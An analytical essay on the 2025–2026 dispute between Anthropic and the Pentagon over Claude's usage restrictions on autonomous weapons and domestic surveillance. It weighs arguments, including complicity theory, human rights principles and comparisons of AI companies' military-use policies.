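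Other measures address the danger more directly. In a memorandum signed in June 2026, Trump directed agencies to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on without prior approval. A vendor could accept that rule and still forbid two uses. In the same memorandum, Trump called for models from several vendors and blamed the previous administration for dependence on single suppliers. That dependence seems to have frightened officials as much as Anthropic's restrictions did. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable. Anthropic offered to keep its models available, on the terms it had proposed, for as long as a move to another provider took. This would have made a planned switch easier but left the restrictions in place.

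### One set of rules for three million people

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read its contracts with the model companies. He said Anthropic's had "25 pages of terms and conditions", including a ban on using Claude to plan strikes with bombs or missiles. He thought the contract was better suited to an insurance company like GEICO.

Michael spent the next three months putting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base and only a laser controlled by AI can stop them. Anthropic agreed to an exception, but Michael objected that there would always be another scenario. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he told Pirate Wires.

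Differing vendor restrictions are hard to follow on a shared platform like GenAI.mil. If one vendor forbade a kind of target analysis and another allowed it, an officer with an urgent task would have to know which model was running and what its maker allowed. The model might also be built into a contractor's product, where the officer cannot see it. Military staff already have to follow the law, and lawyers already advise them on it, so a rule of "any lawful use" gives them nothing new to learn.

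This was a strong argument against 25 pages of terms. It is weaker against Anthropic's final position, because the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions and kept two. Staff can remember two bans, and most would never do work that came near either. Uniform terms also need not allow every lawful use, since the Pentagon could write the same two bans into every vendor's contract.

The remaining problem is borderline cases. A defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a person may count as an autonomous weapon, but hardly anyone wants to forbid it. Whoever writes the ban must either define it to exclude such systems or decide on exceptions as they come up. The most disputed episode in the negotiations was about this choice.

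### The meeting of 4 December 2025

Officials say that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call for permission in the middle of an attack. Albergotti first reported on 24 February 2026 that Michael and Amodei had discussed such an attack in early December. Michael asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft of the contract would have let its models support missile defence.

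On 2 March, Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the supply chain risk designation. In it he said that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but he gave no details. Four days later Pirate Wires published his fuller account, in which Anthropic's side replied that missile defence might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". He said 20 people in the room could confirm it. In a written declaration to the court on 24 March, he dated the meeting to 4 December and said Anthropic's leaders had "expressed" that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's restrictions.

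Michael's accounts do not quite match. In remarks reported by SecurityWeek, he recalled Anthropic answering the missile example with "OK, we'll give you an exception for that", and did not mention a call. The two accounts could describe different moments in three months of talks.

The California court examined the basis for the "approval role" and found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage restrictions. Its account of the facts cites Michael's declaration, dated three weeks after the designation, but no minutes or recording of the meeting. The record does include emails from 4 December onwards in which Michael and Amodei exchanged draft contract language.

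Somebody at Anthropic may well have suggested a call while improvising an answer to a hypothetical question, and the court's finding does not prove otherwise. Michael's irritation would then be understandable, since his scenario allowed 90 seconds to respond. But a remark in a meeting is not binding, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic insisted on such exceptions, and the evidence that it tried to write the call into the contract is very weak. The episode still illustrates why exceptions on request would not work in combat. An unnamed official made that general point to Albergotti without relying on the meeting: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

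### Rivals will arm themselves anyway

Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend.

The reasoning is that an American vendor's usage policy binds only Americans. A rival that automates its weapons will react faster in any exchange decided within seconds. A rival that expects to win such an exchange has less reason to avoid one, so restrictions meant to prevent harm could make war more likely. Michael's example is Golden Dome, the planned, partly space-based American missile shield. AI might have to tell warheads from decoys and choose which weapon to fire, with no time for a person to do either.

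This argument is most convincing for missile defence, where Anthropic says it was willing to help. It is less convincing for weapons that must pick out people or vehicles on a crowded battlefield. Anthropic says it refuses to supply these because Claude cannot yet do the job reliably, and an army gains little from striking quickly if it hits the wrong target. Hegseth may be right that delay is the greater risk, but the strategy includes no estimate of either risk.

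The race has little bearing on mass domestic surveillance, since a foreign arms programme is hardly a reason to analyse Americans' data in bulk. Michael calls such surveillance "not our business". If so, the restriction would barely limit the Pentagon, and officials must object mainly to a company imposing it.

### Software always comes with terms

The government routinely accepts the conditions that companies attach to software. US procurement rules have long directed agencies to buy commercial software under its customary licence if the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for two years, during which it gave the company a security clearance and praised its work. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, described Anthropic's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions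 that the government disliked. At the hearing in May, the company's lawyer argued that the government can simply decline to buy a model it is unhappy with, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Michael's answer is that an armed force is not an ordinary customer. He told Fortune (2026) that a company cannot sell AI to his department and then not "let it do Department of War things". The nature of the product provides a better reply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the battlefield uses of AI keep changing, unlike those of a gun or a jet engine. A restriction on a general-purpose model may therefore turn out to forbid something that neither side had thought of when they signed, after the military has come to rely on the model.

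If nobody can foresee how the military will use a model, a vendor can also take that as a reason to refuse an any-lawful-use clause, because it would be agreeing in advance to uses for which nobody can have tested the model.

The licensing rule is consistent with the Pentagon's position, because an agency need not accept terms that fail to meet its needs. The California court, which ruled for Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. In its April order declining to suspend the designation, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, the D.C. Circuit went further and gave great weight to the burden of keeping an "unwanted vendor" during a war. Whether the Pentagon may also penalise a company for refusing its terms is a separate legal question. But as a customer it can insist on any lawful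 use, and the vendor can decide whether to sell on those terms.

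## The case for supplying the military with limits

A vendor that rejects an any-lawful-use clause may still want to supply the armed forces. Anthropic took this position with the Pentagon, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the fullest defence of it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that democracies need military AI because they can resist autocracies only by matching or outclassing them. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He argued that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

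Amodei applied the rule to four uses. He called mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda altogether illegitimate. He found fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, since democracies could use both to defend themselves, and he asked for great caution and safeguards. Anthropic's two restrictions differ from these judgements. The company refused to let Claude run autonomous weapons, which Amodei thinks a democracy may one day need, and its final offer to the Pentagon contained no separate ban on propaganda. The restrictions came partly from his political principle and partly from a judgement about what Claude could do at the time.

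### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, states that the company has never offered a model to any customer without a usage policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every restriction before Claude could join GenAI.mil, and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

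With only those two limits left, officers could have used Claude to plan missile strikes, which its earlier terms forbade, as long as people still chose the targets and decided to attack. The offer would also have allowed partly autonomous weapons. In his public refusal of 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called those used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

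Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so his statement is weak evidence that no operation was obstructed. It is better evidence that the company had received no complaint about an operation.

### What a maker knows about its model

Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and mistakes are harder to catch when a model acts without supervision. In a weapon, a mistake could kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. Amodei argued that Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about when Claude goes wrong. In an email to Michael on 15 January, which the California court quotes, he wrote that his proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's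 operational expertise.

In February he said publicly that the most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nobody should consider any current language model for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it is "ludicrous even to suggest it" (reprinted in Marcus, *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*). Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, also took its side, warning the California court about the risks of lethal weapons without human oversight (Briseño, 2026, *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*).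 Their support makes it harder to dismiss the restriction as Anthropic's marketing.

A company's knowledge of its own model can justify a warning without justifying a ban. The Pentagon tests each new model, and it knows far more than Anthropic about the weapon, the battlefield and how often soldiers make the same mistakes. It could still decide, after a warning, that a model is good enough for a particular job. The argument also no longer holds once models improve, and Amodei's statement gives no level of reliability at which Anthropic would drop the restriction.

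But Amodei has a second reason, which better models would not remove. In his January essay he feared that AI would leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A drone may carry out an illegal order that trained soldiers might refuse, and greater reliability could make this danger worse. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that a court or legal review panel might have an "off switch" for such weapons. He also wanted a ban on using them against Americans, but accepted that a democracy may need them against foreign enemies.

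### Surveillance with lawful data

Anthropic's argument about surveillance starts from a gap in the law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, but much of what they do is not legally private. In his January essay, Amodei imagined a government recording every conversation held in public, which he thought would probably be constitutional. In the past the recordings would have been nearly useless because nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them, connect them and infer the political loyalties of most citizens.

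Amodei wrote in February that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He added that the intelligence agencies acknowledge the privacy concerns and that members of both parties in Congress have objected. One record reveals little, but AI can combine thousands of them into a picture of a person's life, and can do this for everyone. If Amodei is right about the law, people's privacy has depended on how much work it took to compile these records, and an any-lawful-use clause would allow the Pentagon to compile them with Claude.

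Anthropic also gave a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Most of the argument, though, is a political judgement about how much a state should know about its citizens, and building language models gives a company no special authority on that. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wants Congress to stop the government from buying personal data for bulk analysis. The usage restriction would then be a stopgap, at least for purchased data, until Congress acted.

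In *Brief of Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists as Amici Curiae*, filed with the D.C. Circuit, fourteen Catholic scholars (Camosy, Vukov, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) defend the restriction on other grounds. They argue that private communication serves human relationships, and that a government that mines it treats people as sources of data. They also appeal to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest and most local competent body should make a decision. Mass surveillance, they argue, moves the power to watch and judge people from their communities, including the local police, to a distant authority. They accept that privacy is not an absolute right, but believe mass surveillance would be wrong even if the AI made no errors.

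### Responsibility for foreseeable uses

A company that expects its product to fail at a task, and sells it for that task anyway, bears some of the blame for the resulting harm. Amodei relied on this idea when he wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly" supply a product that endangers troops and civilians. By signing an any-lawful-use clause, Anthropic would have given advance permission for two uses it considered unsafe. It had little reason to assume that the Pentagon would hold back, because Hegseth's strategy treated delay as the greater risk.

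Commanders are responsible for what their weapons do, as the Pentagon could reply, but two parties can share responsibility for the same harm. The disagreement is about whether Anthropic would have done enough by warning the Pentagon and leaving the choice to it. Anthropic thought it would not have, and told the California court that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded.

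Camosy and colleagues reject autonomous weapons in principle. Catholic teaching on just war requires that an attack be proportionate to a legitimate military goal and spare people who are not fighting. The scholars argue that both conditions demand practical judgement about a particular act of force, which they distinguish from "mere pattern matching" and which only a human can exercise. In their view, an autonomous weapon could never meet the conditions, however reliable it became. "War is a human activity," Camosy told Crux (*Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic*, 2026). The scholars write as individuals and do not claim to represent the Church, though they cite the Vatican's call for a global moratorium on these weapons.

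The scholars' argument depends on when the human judgement has to happen. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon into an area that holds only enemy tanks has also judged proportionality and the risk to civilians, but only once, before the weapon picks its targets. The scholars require a separate judgement for each use of force. Someone who cares mainly about how many civilians die might prefer a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The scholars mention that Waymo, the self-driving car company, expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, but they would not accept a weapon that met the same standard.

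### The buyer's freedom and the "unelected executives"

Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. In his emails, Amodei repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems if officials wanted another vendor, and Anthropic's April brief stated that if the two sides could not agree, "they should not work together". Supporting Anthropic in court, 149 former judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", as KVIA, a Texas television station, reported. Former senior national security officials, also supporting it, argued that a company may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, just as the Pentagon may refuse to buy them, according to Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026).

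Former military leaders objected too, mainly to the penalty. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against the company in September. An open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, called it "a category error" to use the supply chain risk designation against an American firm for keeping its safeguards. Its signatories include Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Donald Arthur, a retired vice admiral, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*. The signatories do not necessarily agree with either restriction.

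Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives is strongest if no other vendor could replace Anthropic. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable" and said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. But at the same meeting he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That threat makes sense only if Claude was hard to replace. Amodei pointed out a related contradiction in the government's threats, which treated Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it.

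Amodei partly shares the worry about executives. In his January essay he listed AI companies among the actors who might abuse powerful AI, and he wants outsiders to watch them closely. If he is right, there is some reason to distrust a company that writes rules for a government. But refusing to help the Pentagon spy on people gives Anthropic no power to spy on them itself.

### Where analysis ends and the weapon begins

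Claude can contribute to an attack without being part of an autonomous weapon. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that a model that ranks targets or interprets surveillance footage becomes part of the chain that leads to a strike. The institute wants Anthropic to explain how the military used Claude in the war with Iran, or to investigate if it does not know.

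Four human rights and technology groups made a sharper version of this objection in a brief that supported neither side. Anthropic's restriction on full autonomy overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, according to Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). The groups argue that AI can speed up the kill chain so much that it breaches the laws of war even with people involved, according to Tech Justice Law's summary (2026). The rules they cite include distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians.

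Anthropic can answer that a person still decides, but this protects civilians only if that person has the time and information to catch the model's errors, such as mistaking a school for a barracks. The Catholic scholars' reasoning also supports the objection, because they require human judgement and an officer who approves targets too quickly to assess them has not exercised it.

A contract can easily require that a human make the final decision, but a broader test would also cover the quality of human control. Anthropic reportedly sought assurances about autonomous weapons that lack "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). Such wording might cover a system whose human supervisor merely clicks "approve", but the two sides would have to argue over what counts as appropriate.

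### Why stop at two uses?

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon agreement when Amodei published his January essay. An article in Small Wars Journal accepts that the company's concerns are legitimate but discusses them under the heading "A Selective Ethics". A post on the legal blog Opinio Juris describes the restrictions as mainly a way to manage legal risk. But a company can have both legal and moral motives for a restriction, and the restriction protects the same people in either case.

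Amodei wants democracies to win wars but objects to uses of AI that could help a government dominate its own people, so the charge that Anthropic is inconsistent is unfair. His objection explains why the surveillance restriction covers only Americans, whom the US government could repress most directly. An argument from human dignity is harder to confine to one country, because a foreigner's private conversations matter as much as an American's. Anyone who supports the restriction for that reason should ask Anthropic to extend it to foreigners.

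Amodei's principle does not lead to exactly two restrictions either, because he considers mass propaganda as illegitimate as mass surveillance. A contract that followed his essay closely would have banned both.

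## The case against supplying the military

Many opponents of military AI want vendors to refuse the sale, because they doubt that any restriction would make it acceptable. They disagree about which sales to refuse. In October 2021 Amazon and Google workers wrote that their employers should stop contracting with "any and all militarized organizations" (Common Dreams, 2021), which would rule out every army. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that activist groups launched a day later, objects to one customer, Israel, and wants both companies to cancel Project Nimbus, their $1.22 billion cloud contract with the country, according to Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers in Demanding Amazon and Google End* (2021).

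Others object to certain kinds of military work. In April 2026 hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI off the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed a classified agreement that month. In June human rights groups asked companies, in Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), to stop supplying AI for the kill chain and to refuse contracts with armed forces that commit "possible violations" of international law.

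Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 civil society groups, wants governments to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. A company could support that aim and still sell to armies. Human Rights Watch also sought government action in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), because the Pentagon had just rejected Anthropic's restrictions.

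Pacifists think that war is always wrong, so they would refuse to arm even a country fighting off an invader. Only the 2021 letter comes close to this position, but it objects for a different reason, that such contracts help governments to watch and target the companies' own users. The philosopher John Forge opposes all weapons research, but *The Morality of Weapons Research* makes no pacifist assumptions. Forge argues that weapons are a means to harm, and that harming people without justification is wrong. Designers usually appeal to defence and deterrence, but a design can outlast the war that prompted it, and they cannot know who will use it later. This argument applies only loosely to a language model, which its makers did not design to harm anyone.

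### Contributing to a wrong that would happen anyway

The central moral argument is that a vendor does wrong if it knowingly helps an army kill unjustly, even if a competitor would have helped instead. Someone can accept this and still approve of selling to an army that fights justly, because that sale doesn't contribute to any wrong.

Philosophers call such help complicity. The person who commits the wrong is the principal, and the helper is an accomplice. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) sets out the conditions of the most widely used account, by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. The helper must act voluntarily and make a causal contribution to the wrong. The helper must also believe, or have good reason to believe, that the principal is doing or planning wrong and that their own act will help. Anyone who meets these conditions needs a moral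 justification for the act, which other considerations may provide.

Lepora and Goodin distinguish contributors to a wrong from co-principals, who commit it together. According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they also recognise people who contribute nothing but condone a wrong or consort with the wrongdoer.

A helper's contribution is less obvious when the wrong would have happened anyway. Katz imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man, when ten rocks would have killed him. No single throw made the difference, yet it seems odd to conclude that nobody killed him. Katz suggests counting an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough for the result. If four people vote for a measure that needs three votes, no single vote was needed, but each is a necessary part of a group of three that was enough to pass it.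 Under this test, a helper can still count as a cause even if someone else would have done the same thing. However, Katz admits that a tiny contribution gives only a weak reason to refuse.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, doubts that causation can explain every case of complicity. If hundreds of criminals give far more money than is needed to hire an assassin, one donation may go unused, yet its donor still seems guilty. Christopher Kutz explains this by the donor's intention to take part in a joint project. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends the blame to anyone who knowingly takes part, whether or not they affect the outcome. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, rejects complicity without causation. He thinks accomplices make a difference through what the principal does. If he is right, opponents who call a vendor complicit must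 show that its model affected what an army did.

### A model that summarises intelligence for a strike

Suppose an analyst uses a general-purpose model to condense 300 intercepted messages and surveillance reports into one page, which describes a building as a command post. An officer approves a strike without making the legally required checks, and the strike kills families sheltering inside. The example is invented, but Amnesty International and its co-signatories cite an NBC investigation that found Claude and the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, played a role in supporting attacks on Iran.

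The officer is a principal, as is anyone who ordered the attack knowing that nobody had checked. The vendor would be a co-principal only if its staff had shared in the decision. An engineer working inside the military unit could conceivably share in it, but a company that only supplied the model did not.

How much the vendor contributed depends partly on the model's summary. If the summary left out a message about the families, the error helped to cause their deaths. If it was accurate, the model still contributed to the strike, but less, because staff could have written the same page by hand a few hours later. The contribution is larger if the army could never have attacked so many buildings without the model, and campaigners' complaints about AI and targeting are largely about speed and scale.

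The vendor knew nothing about this building, but Lepora and Goodin's conditions depend on whether it had good reason to expect that the army would make wrongful strikes and that the model would contribute to them. A vendor that has read credible reports of repeated unlawful strikes has such a reason, while one selling to an army that investigates its mistakes and rarely repeats them may not. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the customer's record, so it makes sense for No Tech for Apartheid to single out one contract.

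Suppose the analyst used a competitor's model, while the vendor's own model was filling in travel forms elsewhere in the department. The vendor contributed nothing to these deaths and at most associated itself with the army that caused them. On Kutz's view, it matters what the vendor meant to join. A company that agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage" has joined the army's work more plainly than one whose chatbot an office chose from a catalogue. But joining in lawful work differs from joining in an unlawful strike. On Bazargan-Forward's own theory, people are responsible for what others do at their behest. The vendor is probably not responsible on that theory, because the army does not act on its behalf.

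An individual engineer contributes far less to military work than the company does. Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2023 and worked on routing electricity through power grids. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Alex Turner, who also left DeepMind over the Pentagon agreement, gives a reason to act that does not depend on one person's effect on a war. He argues in *Transformer* that colleagues who pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons should explain why they are staying, renounce the pledge or quit. Otherwise, he thinks, companies and governments will learn that such pledges can be ignored without consequence.

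Being to blame for contributing to a war does not make someone a legitimate target. According to Justice Everywhere's *Causal Contribution in War*, Cécile Fabre, Seth Lazar and Jeff McMahan have suggested that most civilians' contributions are too small or remote to make them legitimate targets.

### Why partial limits may fail

The Google employees' letter also makes a practical argument that even a supporter of every US war could accept. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google cannot see what the Pentagon does with its models there. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarises the letter as concluding that "trust us" would be the only protection against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A model first used to summarise reports can later be used to rank targets without a new purchase.

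Google's agreement allows any lawful government purpose. It also rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which drew on BBC interviews. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who resigned from DeepMind, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to control or veto the Pentagon's uses and to know little about them.

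Amnesty International and its co-signatories reject partial limits. They argue that neither a "human in the loop" nor guardrails in the model can currently prevent harm, because officers come to approve what the system proposes. They also cite reports that Google and Amazon suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government.

This argument is strong against limits that nobody can check, but weaker against limits in general. The Pentagon is unlikely to have fought so hard over Anthropic's two restrictions if they had made no difference. Some campaigners defend limits even though they want more. In February 2026 No Tech for Apartheid published a joint statement urging Amazon, Google and Microsoft to refuse the Pentagon's terms, as HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reported.

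### Dependence and public trust

Critics also fear that a company relying on an army's money may stop objecting to what the army does. The arms industry is a cautionary example. *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), a note by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, describes a "symbiotic relationship" in which officials protect arms companies for economic reasons and senior officers go on to work for them. The group is concerned that governments then approve exports they should refuse.

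For AI companies, dependence on military income is still mostly a prediction. By March 2026 the Pentagon had committed $2.0 million to OpenAI's prototype agreement, which is too little to make OpenAI dependent, though other contracts may bring in more. In 2018, staff opposition led Google to give up its involvement in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Some years later Google removed its pledge on weapons from its AI principles, but this is not evidence that military income caused the change.

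The argument from public trust applies especially to civilian technology. People give chatbots private information, and some may stop if the same company serves an army. In 2024 DeepMind staff wrote that any military involvement "impacts our position as leaders in ethical and responsible AI", according to TIME. Google employees warned in April 2026 of "irreparable damage" to the company's reputation and business, according to People Matters. Even someone who thought a particular war was just could share this worry. But the argument depends on public opinion, so it would no longer apply if customers approved of military work, however bad the work was.

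### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a supplier

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, companies should carry out human rights due diligence: finding out how their business might harm people, acting to prevent that harm and reporting what they did. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop and help to put it right. If its product is only directly linked to the harm, it should use whatever influence it has over the customer to end it.

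The UN Working Group, a panel of independent experts, applied the principles to the arms trade in 2022. It counted software and cloud services as part of the arms sector if customers can use them with weapons. That would include a language model sold to an army. The group also asked for closer checks in armed conflict, as it had in its 2020 report, *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions*.

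The group mainly argued that government approval does not replace a company's own checks. It found that many arms firms treated an export licence as enough. Global Rights Compliance (2025) likewise says that companies "cannot, and should not, shield behind state export controls". The same reasoning applies to a contract clause that permits any lawful use. The government may decide what is lawful, but the vendor still has to ask whether its model is likely to help violate someone's rights.

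In the hypothetical strike, a vendor whose model left out the message about the families probably contributed to the harm. It should stop contributing and help compensate the survivors. If the summary was accurate, the vendor might only be linked to the deaths, and it should press the army to change its procedures. The vendor could not respond in either case without learning about the strike. Amnesty International and its co-signatories conclude that companies must not enter contracts whose risks they cannot meaningfully prevent or reduce.

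The principles do not forbid selling to armies, so a case for refusing every sale for the kill chain also depends on the signatories' factual claim that no current safeguard works. The principles might allow a sale if the vendor could show that the army tested the model, recorded its uses and investigated civilian deaths.

### Self-defence and rival suppliers

The plainest reply is that a just defence needs weapons, and increasingly needs AI. Whether people may kill in self-defence is a question of values, but most opponents who are not pacifists already accept that they may. They can still dispute whether a particular army mainly defends people, and whether a vendor can help it do so without also helping it do wrong, but those questions are largely factual. The reply is strong against the 2021 demand to refuse every army, but much weaker against refusing to supply a particular army because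 of its conduct. It also exposes a problem with the June 2026 statement. Almost any army in a long war is accused of "possible violations", so a strict reading of the statement would stop companies from supplying the victim of an invasion.

A country under attack may depend on foreign suppliers because it cannot build an advanced model itself. If every vendor refused to supply any army, an invader with its own AI industry would keep its models while the defender went without. How much this would hurt the defender is a factual question, and an open-weight model could reduce the harm. Whether a company has a duty to help, or is merely allowed to, is a question of values.

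The other common reply is that if careful companies refuse, less careful ones will take their place. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* recalls that Tony Blair defended British arms exports in a similar way in 2002. The philosopher James Christensen calls this the "inconsequence argument". He answers in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that a sale often leaves victims of oppressive regimes worse off, even when the regime could have bought its weapons elsewhere. One reason is that a sale can harm them through what it expresses. A second supplier's weapons may replace the first's, but its sale adds to that harm.

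Whether other vendors would replace a company that refuses is a factual question, and so is whether a careful vendor makes military AI safer. Turner thinks Google's agreement is evidence that a careful vendor does not, because staff who objected won no binding provision. *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a philosophical defence of the weapons industry, offers a more hopeful view, that principled companies will spread better practices to their customers' countries. The Working Group's account of Yemen is discouraging, because it describes countries that kept exporting arms to states that used them in possible war crimes.

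Even people who agree that a careful vendor would do less harm than the rival that would replace it can disagree, because of their values, about whether it should sell. Gardner imagines kidnappers who order him to torture one innocent person and threaten to torture a hundred if he refuses. Someone who thinks all wrongs matter equally, whoever commits them, may feel bound to obey, while someone who gives special weight to their own wrongs may refuse. Gardner's sympathies are with the first view. A vendor faces a milder form of this choice when it considers selling to an army it distrusts in order to keep out a worse supplier.

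## What each AI company's policy says about military use

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral all accept armed forces as customers. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to pursue AI for weapons, but has since dropped that promise. Meta still bans military use in the terms for its Llama models, but has exempted the United States and a list of allies. The published rules now range from Anthropic's long list of forbidden uses, which it will adjust for a government, to Mistral's open licence, which forbids no uses.

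### Public rules and signed terms

A company writes its usage policy alone, every ordinary customer accepts the same text, and the company can replace it by publishing a new version. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its latest version and Anthropic gave 35. A government can instead negotiate its own terms, which neither side can normally change alone and which usually prevail where they conflict with the standard policy. Google's AI principles are a statement of what it intends to build and sell, not a usage policy or a contract. No customer agrees to them, so Google can rewrite them without breaking a promise to any customer.

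A company's public policy can differ considerably from the terms it signs, as Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon show. In December 2025, Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed selected government agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept all other bans, including those on "the design or use of weapons", domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations". By January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic may not regard a lawful military cyberattack as "malicious", and the page gave foreign intelligence only as an example. But anyone who relied on the page would have underestimated what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

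Signed agreements can also contain limits that a company's public policy lacks. Google's principles no longer mention weapons, but its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon includes a sentence about autonomous weapons.

### OpenAI

OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses on 10 January 2024. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes that day's update as an effort to be "clearer" and to give "more service-specific guidance", but does not mention military work.

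*OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, an anonymous news digest from Sumability, reported that OpenAI would now allow national security uses that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools to protect critical infrastructure. The digest also claimed that OpenAI had dropped its ban on weapons development. This claim seems to be mistaken, because the new policy still did not allow users to "develop or use weapons". An army could now be a customer if it did not use the model for weapons.

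OpenAI later required military customers to get its approval. The October 2025 edition of its *Usage policies* banned use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The current version, published on 21 October 2026 and in effect since 20 November, adds law enforcement to that clause.

The current version of OpenAI's policy bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". Customers may not monitor or profile people's private information without authorisation, or automate high-stakes national security decisions without human review. OpenAI can lift some of these restrictions for a particular partner after considering who the partner is, what it wants to do, which safeguards apply and what it promises in return. Each exception covers only the approved partner and use.

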